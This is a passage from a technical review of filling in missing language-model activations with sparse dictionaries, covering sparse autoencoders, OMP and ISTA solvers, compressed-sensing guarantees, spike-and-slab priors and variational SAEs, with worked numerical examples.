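If the reading is (3, 0), atom 1 with a weight of 3 explains it alone, and the missing values would be 3 and 0. But atom 4 is zero at both observed coordinates, so it doesn't affect the reading. If it were also active, with a weight of 2, we would still read (3, 0), but the missing values would be 5 and 2. The method gives atom 4 a weight of 0 because most atoms are inactive most of the time, not because of any evidence in the reading.

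If the reading is (3, 3), the sparsest explanation is atom 3 with a weight of 3, and the missing values are 0 and 0. Atoms 1 and 2, each with a weight of 3, explain the reading equally well but imply missing values of 3 and 3. If they are the true cause, both filled-in values are off by 3, and the error can't be detected from the observed coordinates because the fit to them is perfect. Choosing the explanation with the fewest atoms also ignores how often those atoms occur. Atoms 1 and 2 might appear together in thousands of texts and atom 3 in hardly any, so the next section replaces the single sparsest code with a distribution over codes.

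If the four weights are independent with mean zero and equal variance, the Gaussian formula for the same dictionary estimates the missing values as 2 and −1 for the reading (3, 0), and as 1 and 1 for the reading (3, 3). These estimates are compromises that match none of the simple explanations above. The sparse method picks one explanation, so its estimate is exact if that explanation is correct but can be far off if it isn't.

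Filling gaps is in one respect easier than identifying features, because it only requires all the plausible codes that fit x_O to agree on x_M. For example, atoms 1 and 2 add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do atoms 3 and 4. Even the complete vector (3, 3, 3, 3) therefore has two equally sparse codes, so a researcher can't tell which features were active. This ambiguity doesn't affect reconstruction, because both codes give the same activations.

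### Finding the sparsest code

Step 2 is hard to solve exactly. There are about 10¹⁴² ways to choose 64 atoms out of 4,096, and no known shortcut always finds the best choice. Two approximations are common.

One replaces the number of active atoms with the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖z‖₁, and minimizes

½‖x_O − D_O z‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where a larger λ gives a sparser code. The first term is a masked loss, meaning that it counts errors only at observed coordinates. The algorithm ISTA starts from z = 0 and repeats the step

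z ← shrink(z + η D_Oᵀ(x_O − D_O z))

where η is a small step size and "shrink" moves every weight toward zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. In our example with the reading (3, 0) and non-negative weights, atoms 1 and 3 both gain weight in the first step because both match the 3 at coordinate 1. Atom 3 then loses its weight again, because it also predicts a positive value at coordinate 3, where we observed 0. Atom 4 never moves. FISTA is a faster version of the same algorithm.

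The other approximation, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), adds one atom at a time until it has k atoms. At each step, it picks the atom that best matches the part of x_O still unexplained, then refits the weights of all atoms chosen so far by least squares.

Gaps affect the two methods differently. The penalty λ lowers the weight of an isolated atom by λ/s, where s is the squared length of the atom's observed part. With λ = 0.1 and atoms of length 1, each weight falls by 0.1 when the vector is complete. If only a quarter of an atom's squared length lies in observed coordinates, its weight falls by 0.4, so the reconstructed values are too small. Refitting the weights without the penalty, once we know which atoms are active, removes this bias. Neither method can avoid amplifying noise. If the observed part of an atom has length 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the reading along that direction becomes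 an error of 0.5 in the weight, and step 3 carries this error into the missing coordinates.

A good fit to x_O is weak evidence that the code is right, because when a dictionary has more atoms than there are observed coordinates, some code usually fits any reading perfectly. As in ridge regression, one can choose λ or k by testing several values on complete activations, after hiding the same kinds of coordinates that are missing from the log.

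### When the measurements determine the code

Compressed sensing gives conditions under which a sparse code can be recovered from few measurements. These conditions apply to the matrix that maps the code to the measurements. This matrix is D_O if we observe individual coordinates, and AD if the log contains the weighted sums y = Ax.

Incoherence requires that no two columns of this matrix point in nearly the same direction. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between two columns. It cannot be zero when there are more columns than rows. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues note, n columns with m rows have a coherence of at least

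√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For 4,096 atoms and 512 coordinates, this is 0.041. A standard theorem guarantees that both approximations above find the true code if fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 atoms are active, which here means at most 12, even with the best possible dictionary. The SAE in Mendoza-Smith's study uses 64. The guarantee is so weak because it covers the worst possible combination of atoms, and typical combinations are easier. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a simple decoder that reads all atoms in one step, with weights of 0 or 1. They proved that it recovers every combination of up to roughly √d active atoms in the most evenly spread dictionaries, and most random combinations of up to roughly d/log n.

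Hiding coordinates can raise the coherence. In our example, the cosine between atoms 1 and 3 is 0.5 across all four coordinates but 0.71 across the two observed ones.

The restricted isometry property is a condition on groups of atoms. A matrix B has this property for s-sparse codes if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Bz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zero weights and some δ below 1. B then roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. To tell codes with k active atoms apart, we need the property for s = 2k, because the difference between two such codes can have 2k non-zero weights. If B maps no such difference to zero, no two codes give the same measurement. D_O in our example fails already for s = 1, since it maps atom 4 to zero.

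Recovering a code with k active features out of n requires on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 active features out of a million, where nonlinear recovery takes about 920 measurements and linear recovery takes about 20,000. The figure of 920 leaves out a constant factor. In the paper's experiments, with 50 to 200 features, recovery became nearly perfect at about 2k ln(n/k) measurements, which would double the figure to about 1,840. By the same rule, a fingerprint of 32 random sums, one of the sizes that Karvonen and colleagues tested, would be enough to recover a code with about two active atoms out of 4,096, which is far too few for the dictionaries in use.

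### Random sums and single neurons

Random weighted sums meet these conditions with high probability. Let v = D(z − z′) be the difference between the activations that two codes produce, and let P be a random matrix with m rows of independent Gaussian entries, each with variance 1/m. Then ‖Pv‖² is the average of m independent estimates of ‖v‖², one from each row, so its typical relative error is √(2/m), or 4.5% for m = 1,000, whatever the direction of v. The chance of a large distortion falls exponentially with m, and the number of possible supports grows roughly like (n/k)ᵏ, whose logarithm is k log(n/k). A number of rows proportional to k log(n/k) is therefore enough to keep all the sparse codes distinguishable at once, provided that the full dictionary gives them well-separated activations.

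Sampling single neurons gives no such protection, because the direction of v matters. A random half of the coordinates contains about half of v's squared length if v is spread evenly over them, but if v lies in only two coordinates, the sample misses both about a quarter of the time, and no algorithm can then recover v from the observed coordinates. Training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing complete vectors, which does not require atoms, or the differences between combinations of atoms, to be visible in every subset of neurons.

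This seems to conflict with the finding of Nanda, Speicher and colleagues that random neurons supported better classification than the same number of random sums. But they could both be true of the same layer, because the linear probes in that study needed only the directions that separate a few classes, while the argument here concerns every sparse code and a nonlinear solver. To test which kind of log is better for filling gaps, one could take complete activations, keep only random neurons or the same number of random sums, and compare the reconstructions.

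The guarantees also assume that the choice of measurements doesn't depend on x. A log that keeps only the largest activations breaks this assumption, but it also bounds the unsaved values, and each entry of D_M z must stay within that bound. Suppose the log in our example saves every value above 1. Atoms 1 and 2 then can't explain the reading (3, 3), because they imply missing values of 3, which the log would have saved.

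Compressed sensing requires a known matrix, even with good measurements. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) points out that this is unrealistic for a neural network, because nobody knows its features in advance. The dictionary has to be learned from activations, so every guarantee depends on how well it was learned.

### Why an SAE encoder can't take a vector with gaps

An SAE doesn't search for a code. Its encoder computes one in a single step. For the TopK variant, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

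z = TopK(W(x − b))

where W is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. Each result is a sum over all coordinates of x, so a gap affects every weight that draws on it.

Filling the gaps with zeros lets the encoder run, but it cannot distinguish those zeros from measured ones. Suppose x = (3, 3, 0, 0), which is atom 1 with a weight of 3, and the encoder takes the dot product of x with each atom, halves the results and keeps the largest. For the complete vector it computes 3, 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and selects atom 1. With coordinates 2 and 4 missing and set to zero, it computes 1.5, 0, 1.5 and 0, a tie between atoms 1 and 3. The masked loss distinguishes them, because atom 3 would have produced a 3 at coordinate 3, where we observed 0. The encoder cannot use this mismatch because it scores each atom separately.

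Preprocessing spreads the error from zero-filling to the observed coordinates. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then scale the vector to length 1. This turns (3, 3, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), but the zero-filled (3, 0, 0, 0) into (0.87, −0.29, −0.29, −0.29). The encoder therefore receives the wrong values for coordinates 1 and 3, even though both were observed without error.

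We can still use the dictionary of such an SAE. The original vector equals its average times the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), plus its scale times the offset b, plus a combination of atoms. The average and the scale are unknown when coordinates are missing, but we can treat them as ordinary weights. To do this, we add the all-ones vector and b to the dictionary as two extra columns, with no sparsity penalty on their weights, and solve for all the weights together from the observed coordinates.

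The alternative is to train a new encoder on complete activations with some coordinates hidden at random. The encoder receives the remaining values and a list of which coordinates are missing, and is trained to reproduce the complete vector through the dictionary. It can learn which atoms tend to occur together, and it is much faster once trained. If atoms 1 and 2 caused 90% of the (3, 3) readings in the training data and atom 3 caused the rest, the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is 2.7 for each missing value, a much better guess than the sparsest code's 0.

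The disadvantage is that the encoder is fitted to its training data, including the pattern of gaps. An encoder trained on random gaps may do badly on a log that is missing a fixed block of neurons, or on texts that combine familiar features in new ways. Solving under a masked loss handles any pattern of gaps with the existing dictionary, but takes many iterations per vector. LISTA is a compromise between the two, a network whose layers imitate the steps of ISTA. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, it needs 10 to 20 layers, while ISTA takes more than 100 iterations. There seems to be no published comparison of these options on activations with gaps.

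Extra information can also help select a code when more than one fits the observed values. Caiafa and colleagues consider images of a handwritten 3 and 8 whose right halves are identical. If only the right half is observed, two pairs of atoms fit it equally well. Their method learns the dictionary, the codes and the classifier together, so a training image's label helps select its code. If a log recorded the network's final prediction along with some activations, the prediction could help select a code in a similar way.

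### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

When a sparse reconstruction is poor, either the atoms or the code may be wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data to distinguish the two. They drew sparse features with known weights, mixed them into fewer dimensions with a random matrix, and gave the methods only the mixtures. Because they knew the true dictionary, they could measure how closely the recovered weights matched the true ones, using an average correlation that equals 1 for perfect recovery.

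FISTA with the true dictionary scored at least 0.95 at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the measurements contained enough information. SAEs scored about 0.15 to 0.4. Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary made little difference, and varying λ over three orders of magnitude brought modest gains at most. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes with FISTA and updating the atoms, scored about 0.75 to 0.95. The SAEs therefore failed mainly because their atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

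TopK SAEs did much better on small problems. With 100 features, their atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions. This advantage disappeared at 5,000 features, where the atoms of both SAEs and classical dictionary learning had cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.35. The TopK encoder activated the right number of atoms, about ten, but only 3% of them were correct. At 10,000 features, the recovery score of classical dictionary learning fell to about 0.3. With 100 features, increasing the training data from 100 to 1,000 vectors raised the score of classical dictionary learning from about 0.5 to 0.98, but the SAEs stayed below 0.5 however much data they had.

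Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so for real activations the study compared how well classifiers could label texts from the codes. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over eight datasets.

| Model and layer | Atoms | Classical dictionary learning | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 2,048 | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

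The difference on Pythia-70M is about as large as the variation between training runs. On Gemma-2-2B, classical dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. This agrees with the synthetic results but is much weaker evidence, because a classifier can do well with a dictionary whose atoms are wrong.

Wrong atoms probably cause more error when some coordinates are missing. With a complete vector, several wrong atoms can combine to approximate the right answer, and the fit constrains their sum at every coordinate. When the fit constrains only the observed coordinates, the estimates of the missing values depend on each atom having the right relation between its observed and missing parts, which an atom pointing in the wrong direction lacks.

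Better solvers do improve reconstruction, even with an unchanged dictionary. On layer 3 of Pythia-70M, Mendoza-Smith replaced a standard SAE's encoder with OMP, and the relative error fell from 0.343 to 0.270. In squared terms, the unexplained part fell from about 12% to 7%. This is consistent with the synthetic study, which measured recovery of the true codes rather than reconstruction of the activations. OMP found a better combination of the available atoms, which may or may not be the network's own features. On an ordinary processor, a plain version of OMP handled 3 tokens per second, compared with about 67,000 for the encoder.

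### Dictionaries with few entries per atom

Mendoza-Smith studies expander SAEs, which restrict each atom to a small random set of coordinates. Training adjusts only the values at those coordinates, and the atom's other entries stay at zero. For a layer of Qwen2.5-3B with 2,048 coordinates, using seven entries per atom reduces a dictionary of 16,384 atoms from 33.6 million learned values to 114,688, a factor of 293.

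The study measures the effect of this with the share of loss recovered. Setting a whole layer to zero makes the language model's predictions much worse, and the score is the fraction of this damage avoided by using the reconstruction instead. The small dictionary scored 0.828 and the full one 0.983, so the small one kept 84% of the full one's performance. On Llama-3.2-1B, the scores were 0.608 and 0.958. Gao and colleagues warn that such scores make poor reconstructions look good, because zeroing a layer does so much damage. The relative error on Qwen2.5-3B supports this warning, at 0.764 for the small dictionary and 0.489 for the full one. An error of 0.764 leaves more than half of the squared length unexplained, so the reconstruction is a poor basis for filling in individual values.

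OMP again improved the results, raising the small dictionary's score from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama-3.2-1B. On Pythia-70M, it reduced the relative error with seven entries per atom from 0.533 to 0.452. OMP also needs much less computation with short atoms. An implementation written for them processed about 13,000 tokens per second on a GPU, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder.

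Mendoza-Smith also proved a uniqueness theorem, under which a complete, noise-free activation has only one code with k active atoms if two conditions hold together. Any group of up to 2k atoms must touch many different coordinates, and the entries within each atom must be similar in size. The trained models don't meet these conditions. With 64 active atoms, a group of 128 atoms has 896 entries but only 512 coordinates to put them in, so at least 43% of the entries fall on coordinates already in use. With that much overlap, the theorem would require the largest entry in any atom to be at most about 8% larger than it would be if all seven were equal. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee for these models.

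Short atoms are more likely to be hidden completely when coordinates are missing. If a random half of the coordinates is unobserved, all seven entries of an atom are hidden with probability 1/128. In a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, about 128 atoms then have no observed entries, like atom 4 in the worked example. With 30 entries per atom, this practically never happens. A dictionary designed for logs with gaps would therefore need longer atoms than one designed only to save storage.

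### Stored activations as atoms

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) uses real activation vectors as dictionary atoms instead of learning them, and needs no trained encoder. The algorithm goes through a collection of texts and tries to reconstruct each new activation from the atoms already in the dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, it scales that activation to length 1 and adds it to the dictionary. It finds codes with matching pursuit, a simpler relative of OMP.

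Building such a dictionary takes about 1% of the time and data that training an SAE takes. For GPT-2 Small it took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. Leask and colleagues could therefore build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a single consumer graphics card, using a million activations. On two Pythia models, their dictionaries generally recovered a larger share of the loss than the oldest type of SAE, but not a larger share than the newer TopK type. On Gemma-2-2B, they recovered substantially less than SAEs did.

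ITDA has an advantage over an SAE for recovering missing activations because it has no encoder that expects a complete vector. One can run the pursuit on the observed coordinates and estimate the missing ones from the stored vectors. The network produced the observed and missing parts of each atom on the same token, so the relation between them is one that actually occurred in the network. ITDA could be useful for a model that its owner has withdrawn, since a modest collection of complete activations saved beforehand would be enough to build the dictionary.

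The simpler form of matching pursuit never revises a weight after choosing an atom, which is a drawback here. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain that if two active atoms have length 1 and a cosine of ρ, the first one chosen gets its own weight plus ρ times the other's. If the first atom's true weight is 3, the other's is 2, and the cosine is 0.5, the first gets a weight of 4 instead of 3. Missing entries can increase the cosine between the observed parts of two atoms, which increases this error. OMP is safer for incomplete vectors because it refits all the weights after each choice.

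## Uncertainty about which dictionary elements are active

A single sparse code gives one estimate of the missing activations but no indication of how wrong that estimate may be, even when the code fits the observed coordinates perfectly. An error bar requires a distribution over codes, which we get by combining the observed coordinates with a prior that specifies how often each atom is active and how large its weights tend to be.

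Researchers have tested the classical methods in this section on synthetic signals and images, and the newer ones mostly on complete activations. No one seems to have published a test on missing activations.

### Two atoms that fit equally well

Suppose an activation vector has three coordinates, and we observe that the first two are (2, 0). The dictionary contains atoms A = (1, 0, 1) and B = (1, 0, −1), and exactly one of them is active. Either atom with a weight of 2 fits the observed values exactly, but A implies that the missing coordinate is 2, while B implies that it is −2.

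If both atoms are equally common and their weights have the same distribution, each explanation has a probability of 50%. The mean of the missing value is then 0, which neither atom produces, and the standard deviation is 2. If atom A is active in 90% of cases and atom B in 10%, the mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6. The variance is 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 3.6² = 1.44, so the standard deviation is 1.2.

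These means and standard deviations are correct, but interpreting them as Gaussian distributions is misleading. In the 50/50 case, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 puts 38% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the true value never lies. In the 90/10 case, the Gaussian 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 4.0 and excludes −2, which is the true value 10% of the time. Reporting both candidates with their probabilities would be more accurate.

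An L1 penalty can't choose between the atoms. Both have the observed part (1, 0), so for non-negative weights the method minimizes

½(2 − z_A − z_B)² + λ(z_A + z_B)

which depends only on the sum of the weights. With λ = 0.1, the best sum is 1.9. The codes (1.9, 0), (0, 1.9) and (0.95, 0.95) are equally good, and they imply missing values of 1.9, −1.9 and 0. ISTA starts with both weights at zero and changes them by the same amount at every step, so it ends at 0.95 each and fills in 0. A larger penalty on atom B would make atom A win, but the output would still be a single number, with no sign of the alternative.

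*Bayesian Compressive Sensing* (Ji, Xue and Carin, 2007) explains that the L1 code is the most probable code under a Laplace prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Computing the whole posterior under this prior would not solve the problem. Without noise, every nonnegative split of the 2 between the atoms is equally probable, so the missing value is as likely to be 0 as 2. The Laplace prior favors small weights but gives zero probability to a weight being exactly zero, so it can't represent the possibility that only one of the atoms is active.

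### The spike-and-slab prior

A spike-and-slab prior gives each weight a definite chance of being zero:

- with probability 1 − π_i, z_i = 0 (the spike)
- with probability π_i, z_i comes from a Gaussian with mean m_i and variance v_i (the slab)

Sheikh and Lücke (2016), in *Select-and-Sample for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, write each weight as the product of a switch, which is 0 or 1, and a Gaussian strength. The switches that equal 1 form the support S. Once we fix the support, everything is Gaussian, and the formulas for predicting missing neurons from observed ones apply. The probability of a support is

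p(S | x_O) ∝ p(S) × p(x_O | S)

The posterior probability of a support, meaning a set of active atoms, is proportional to how common that set is multiplied by how likely the reading is if exactly those atoms are active, averaged over their possible weights. The posterior for x_M is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each support.

The second factor can favor one atom even when both fit perfectly. Suppose atoms A and B are equally common and their weights average 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 2 for B. A reading of 2 is then 2.2 times as likely under B, so B's probability rises to 69% and the mean of the missing value becomes −0.77.

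Our example assumed that exactly one atom is active, but independent switches also allow both to be active. If each atom is active 1% of the time and both slabs have a standard deviation of 2, the probability that both are active, given the reading, is only 0.5%. If each is active 20% of the time, that probability rises to 10%. When both are active, the two weights could be any pair that adds up to 2, so the missing value could lie well outside the range from −2 to 2.

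A prior can also record which atoms occur together. In the earlier example with four atoms, the reading (3, 3) has two explanations. Atom 3 alone implies missing values of 0 and 0, while atoms 1 and 2 together imply 3 and 3. If the slabs have mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and the noise has standard deviation 0.3, the reading is about 12 times as likely under atom 3, because two independent weights would rarely be equal. But if the reference texts contain the pair 90 times as often as atom 3 alone, the pair is nearly eight times as probable given the reading, and the missing values are close to 3 and 3 with about 89% probability. Independent switches can't represent such a pair, so the prior has to store the frequencies of combinations as well as those of single atoms.

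Computing the posterior exactly requires summing over all possible supports. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ of them, or about 10¹²³³, so every practical method approximates the sum.

### Three sources of variance

No dictionary describes activations perfectly, so we write the missing part as x_M = D_M z + e, where e is what the dictionary leaves out. If e is independent of the code and of the observed coordinates, the uncertainty about x_M splits into three parts:

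Cov(x_M | x_O) = Cov_S( E[x_M | S, x_O] ) + E_S( D_M Cov(z | S, x_O) D_Mᵀ ) + R

The first term is uncertainty about which atoms are active. It measures how much the estimate varies across plausible supports. The second is uncertainty about how strongly those atoms are active, averaged over the supports. The third, R, is the covariance of e.

In the 90/10 example, suppose noise also leaves the active atom's weight uncertain, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the dictionary's error at coordinate 3 has a standard deviation of 0.4. Not knowing which atom is active contributes a variance of 1.44, the weight contributes 0.09, and the dictionary's error contributes 0.16. The total is 1.69, a standard deviation of 1.3. Knowing which atom was active would reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, while measuring coordinate 1 more precisely could remove at most the 0.09 of variance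 from the weight.

The same split applies to a single weight. Kuzin, Isupova and Mihaylova (2018), in *Uncertainty propagation in neural networks for sparse coding*, give a formula for the variance of a spike-and-slab variable, which we can rearrange as

π v + π(1 − π) m²

The first term comes from uncertainty about the atom's strength, and the second from uncertainty about whether it is active. For an atom that is active with probability 0.8 and, when active, has a weight with mean m = 3 and variance 0.25, the terms are 0.2 and 1.44. Uncertainty about whether an atom is active matters most for strong atoms, because the second term grows with the square of m.

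We can estimate R by running the dictionary on complete activations held out from training and recording its errors, which can be large, as Mendoza-Smith's results show. The dictionary also makes errors at the observed coordinates, so the noise variance used to compare supports has to include them. Suppose one support's squared error is larger by 1 than another's. With a noise variance of 0.25, the reading is about 7 times less likely under the support with the larger error. If omitting the dictionary's errors reduced the variance to 0.01, the reading would be e⁵⁰ times less likely under that support, and we would wrongly treat the choice of support as settled.

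All of this assumes the dictionary is correct. If its atoms point in the wrong directions, the probabilities of the supports are also wrong, and none of the three terms includes that error.

### Bayesian compressive sensing

Ji and colleagues don't search over supports. They give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and its own variance v_i, and estimate these variances from the measurement. The algorithm repeats two steps:

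1. With the current variances, compute the Gaussian posterior of the weights, which has means μ_i and covariance matrix Σ.
2. Replace each v_i with μ_i² / (1 − Σ_ii/v_i), and update the estimate of the noise variance.

Most of the v_i shrink to practically zero, which removes those atoms. To get error bars for missing activations, we would use D_O as the measurement matrix and compute D_M Σ D_Mᵀ.

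In one test, Ji and colleagues recovered a signal of 512 values, 20 of them non-zero, from 100 slightly noisy random weighted sums. Their method had a relative error of 0.015 and took 0.46 seconds, while an L1 method had an error of 0.158 and took 1.66 seconds. On a photograph of a Mondrian painting, the L1 method was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.142 compared with 0.150, but it took 162 seconds instead of 15.

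The error bars also help decide what to measure next. Ji and colleagues choose the weighted sum whose value is most uncertain given the measurements so far. Over 100 simulated runs, this gave a smaller average error than choosing sums at random. Someone logging activations could use the same rule to decide which further sums to save, as long as the activations are still available.

The method ends with a single Gaussian, so it can't report two candidates. In our two-atom example, the reading only determines the sum of the two prior variances, v_A + v_B, which should be about 4. If the algorithm starts with equal variances, they stay equal, and it estimates the missing value as 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Ji and colleagues use a faster version that adds or removes one atom at a time. That version would add one of the two atoms, stop because the other can't improve the fit, and report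 2 or −2 with an error bar that reflects only measurement noise. The error bars therefore describe uncertainty about how strongly the selected atoms are active, and they can entirely leave out uncertainty about the selection. The method also can't use the fact that atom A is nine times as common as atom B, because it treats all atoms alike before the measurement.

### Learning the dictionary from incomplete data

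The methods so far need a dictionary, which is usually learned from complete activations. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Sparse Image Representations* (Zhou et al., 2009) learns the dictionary from the damaged image itself, together with the supports and the missing pixels. Training images can help but aren't necessary.

The prior on how often atoms are active is a beta process. In a practical version with K candidate atoms, the probability π_i that atom i is active comes from a beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters a/K and b(K − 1)/K. When K is large, most of the π_i are close to zero, and each image patch uses about a/b atoms on average, regardless of K. One can therefore start with more atoms than necessary, and the data determine how many remain in use.

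A sampler for such a model repeats three steps:

1. For each patch, draw the switches and weights, using only its observed pixels.
2. For each atom, draw its value at each pixel position, using only the patches in which that pixel is observed.
3. Draw the usage probabilities and the noise variance.

Each round fills in all the missing pixels, and the spread of their values across many rounds is the error bar. Because the atoms change between rounds, this spread includes uncertainty about the dictionary.

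This could help with a log that contains no complete activation vector, provided that different vectors are missing different coordinates. If coordinate 3 is missing from every vector, step 2 has no data for it. In our example, we could not learn that atoms A and B differ, because they differ only at coordinate 3. Each pair of coordinates should also appear together in many vectors, because otherwise there is little evidence of how the two are related.

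### Sampling or variational inference

Sampling and variational inference are the two main ways to approximate a posterior over codes. Gibbs sampling draws one weight at a time, given the current values of all the others. With a spike-and-slab prior, each draw is easy because the distribution of one weight given the rest is also a spike and a slab. Over a long enough run, each support appears in the samples in proportion to its probability, so in our 90/10 example, 90% of the samples would use atom A.

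However, a long enough run may be impractical. To switch from atom A to atom B one weight at a time, the sampler has to pass through a state in which both atoms are active, which the prior makes rare, or a state in which neither is active, which leaves the reading of 2 unexplained. A short run may therefore stay on its starting atom and greatly underestimate the uncertainty. A step that swaps two atoms at once would help. According to Sheikh and Lücke, the largest applications of pure sampling to this model had a few hundred atoms.

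Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. The most common choice is a factored distribution, in which every atom has its own switch probability and weight distribution, independent of the others. This is fast, and Sheikh and Lücke report applications with up to thousands of atoms.

A factored distribution can represent several supports at once, but it can't represent that one atom is active only when another isn't. Two independent switches at 50% would leave both atoms off a quarter of the time and both on a quarter of the time, although each of these states is very unlikely given the reading. The usual measure of closeness heavily penalizes giving probability to states that have almost none under the posterior. The best factored distribution in our example therefore puts nearly all its probability on one atom, and its error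 bar is much too small. Factored distributions work well when the uncertainties about different atoms are unrelated. If an atom is zero at every observed coordinate, its switch keeps its prior probability.

For each data point, Sheikh and Lücke score every atom by how well it alone would explain that point, keep the best ones, set the others to zero and run Gibbs sampling on the ones they kept. They prove that this is equivalent to sampling from a smaller spike-and-slab model that contains only the selected atoms. The sampler can represent alternatives such as "A or B, but not both" as long as both atoms were selected.

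The method was tested on images, with up to 40 selected atoms per data point. When an activation has missing coordinates, we could compute the scores from the observed ones. But 40 atoms would be too few for an SAE with 64 active atoms. The selection should be considerably larger than the number of active atoms to include the alternatives.

Kuzin and colleagues extend the factored approach with a version of LISTA that passes a spike-and-slab distribution for each weight from layer to layer. To test the variances, they repeatedly added the most uncertain image of a handwritten digit to the training set, and the network improved more than with randomly chosen images. They conclude that the network's posterior is an adequate estimate of the true one. However, the test only supports the claim that the variances are in roughly the right order, because the same images would be chosen if the variances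 were all ten times too small.

### Variational SAEs

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each weight in the code. The decoder receives weights drawn at random from the resulting distribution. During training, a penalty keeps this distribution close to a fixed prior, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Several groups have combined VAEs with SAEs, which might provide the error bars that SAEs lack.

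The first results came from *Basic Method*, a post by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) that compared a VAE with an SAE on small synthetic datasets with correlated features. The VAE had a lower reconstruction error in every case, for example 0.025 instead of 0.032. But it also used more of its 32 code entries, 15 instead of 12 in that case, which could account for some of the improvement.

Baker and Li (2025), two members of the same group, later reached a negative conclusion about language-model activations in the latest version of *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied complete 512-coordinate activations from a one-layer language model, using dictionaries of 2,048 atoms with 256 active at a time. Their variational SAE's encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each atom, draws a random weight for each, and keeps the 256 largest weights.

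In the public version, the standard deviation is fixed at 1 and the code never draws random weights. Baker and Li show that the training objective is then the same as that of a TopK SAE with a penalty on the squared weights. The stated standard deviation has no effect on the output and can't serve as an error bar.

When Baker and Li turned on random sampling and let the network learn the standard deviations, the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329. Removing the penalty that ties the distribution to the prior raised it only to 0.351. The loss came mainly from the noise, which changed the set of selected atoms. In an ordinary TopK SAE, the gap between the last atom selected and the next one is typically 0.0001, while the smallest standard deviation the code allows is 0.05. Baker and Li tried several starting values for the noise and encoded the same token twice with each trained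 model. The last column of the table converts their measure of overlap into an approximate number of atoms.

| Initial standard deviation of the noise | Variance explained | Atoms in common, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.900 | 256 |
| 0.05 | 0.749 | 116 |
| 0.08 | 0.720 | 106 |
| 0.14 | 0.611 | 74 |
| 0.22 | 0.471 | 50 |
| 0.61 | 0.252 | 36 |

Two random sets of 256 atoms would share 32 on average. The encoder had the complete activation both times, so the differences between draws came from its own noise and don't measure uncertainty about which atoms are active. With JumpReLU, which selects every atom above a learned threshold, about 83% of the atoms matched between draws at the lowest noise level, but the variance explained was only 0.785, compared with 0.921 without noise.

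These results come from one small model and one dictionary size, and they are evidence against this particular design more than against probabilistic codes in general. The design uses a Gaussian prior, which has no spike at zero, and adds the noise before a strict cutoff. Baker and Li suggest a spike-and-slab prior or a random switch separate from the weight.

The Probabilistic TopK SAE (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models*) has such a switch. It uses the Binary Concrete distribution, a smooth approximation of an on/off draw that allows training by gradient descent. On GPT-2 and Qwen3, the method gave better results than its competitors when few atoms were active, and more of its atoms stayed in use. Li and colleagues also report that the size of a weight is more closely correlated with confidence that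 the feature is present. That makes the weights more informative, but it doesn't show that the confidence is calibrated. If features are present 60% of the time when the stated confidence is 90%, and 30% of the time when it is 50%, confidence is correlated with presence but both stated figures are too high.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents VAEase, a hybrid of the two kinds of autoencoder that uses the standard deviation to turn code entries on or off. An ordinary VAE fills unneeded code entries with random noise, and its decoder avoids the noise by ignoring those entries for every input. The VAE therefore tends to use the same entries for all inputs, unlike an SAE. VAEase multiplies each randomly drawn weight by 1 − σ, where σ is the weight's standard deviation. Since σ is close to 1 for an unused entry and close to 0 for a used one, the decoder receives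 approximately 0 for the unused entry and an almost unchanged weight for the used one.

Lu and colleagues trained several models on about 2.1 million complete activation vectors from a Pythia model. VAEase had the lowest reconstruction error, 39.5, with an average of 22.5 active entries. A TopK SAE had an error of 45.1 with 30 active entries, and an ordinary VAE had an error of 48.0 with 88. VAEase may provide a better dictionary, but its σ doesn't measure uncertainty about which entries are active. A σ near 1 means that the encoder isn't using the entry, not that the feature's presence is uncertain. In the theoretical optimum that Lu and colleagues analyze, σ is always close to 0 or 1, so it has no intermediate values to represent such uncertainty.

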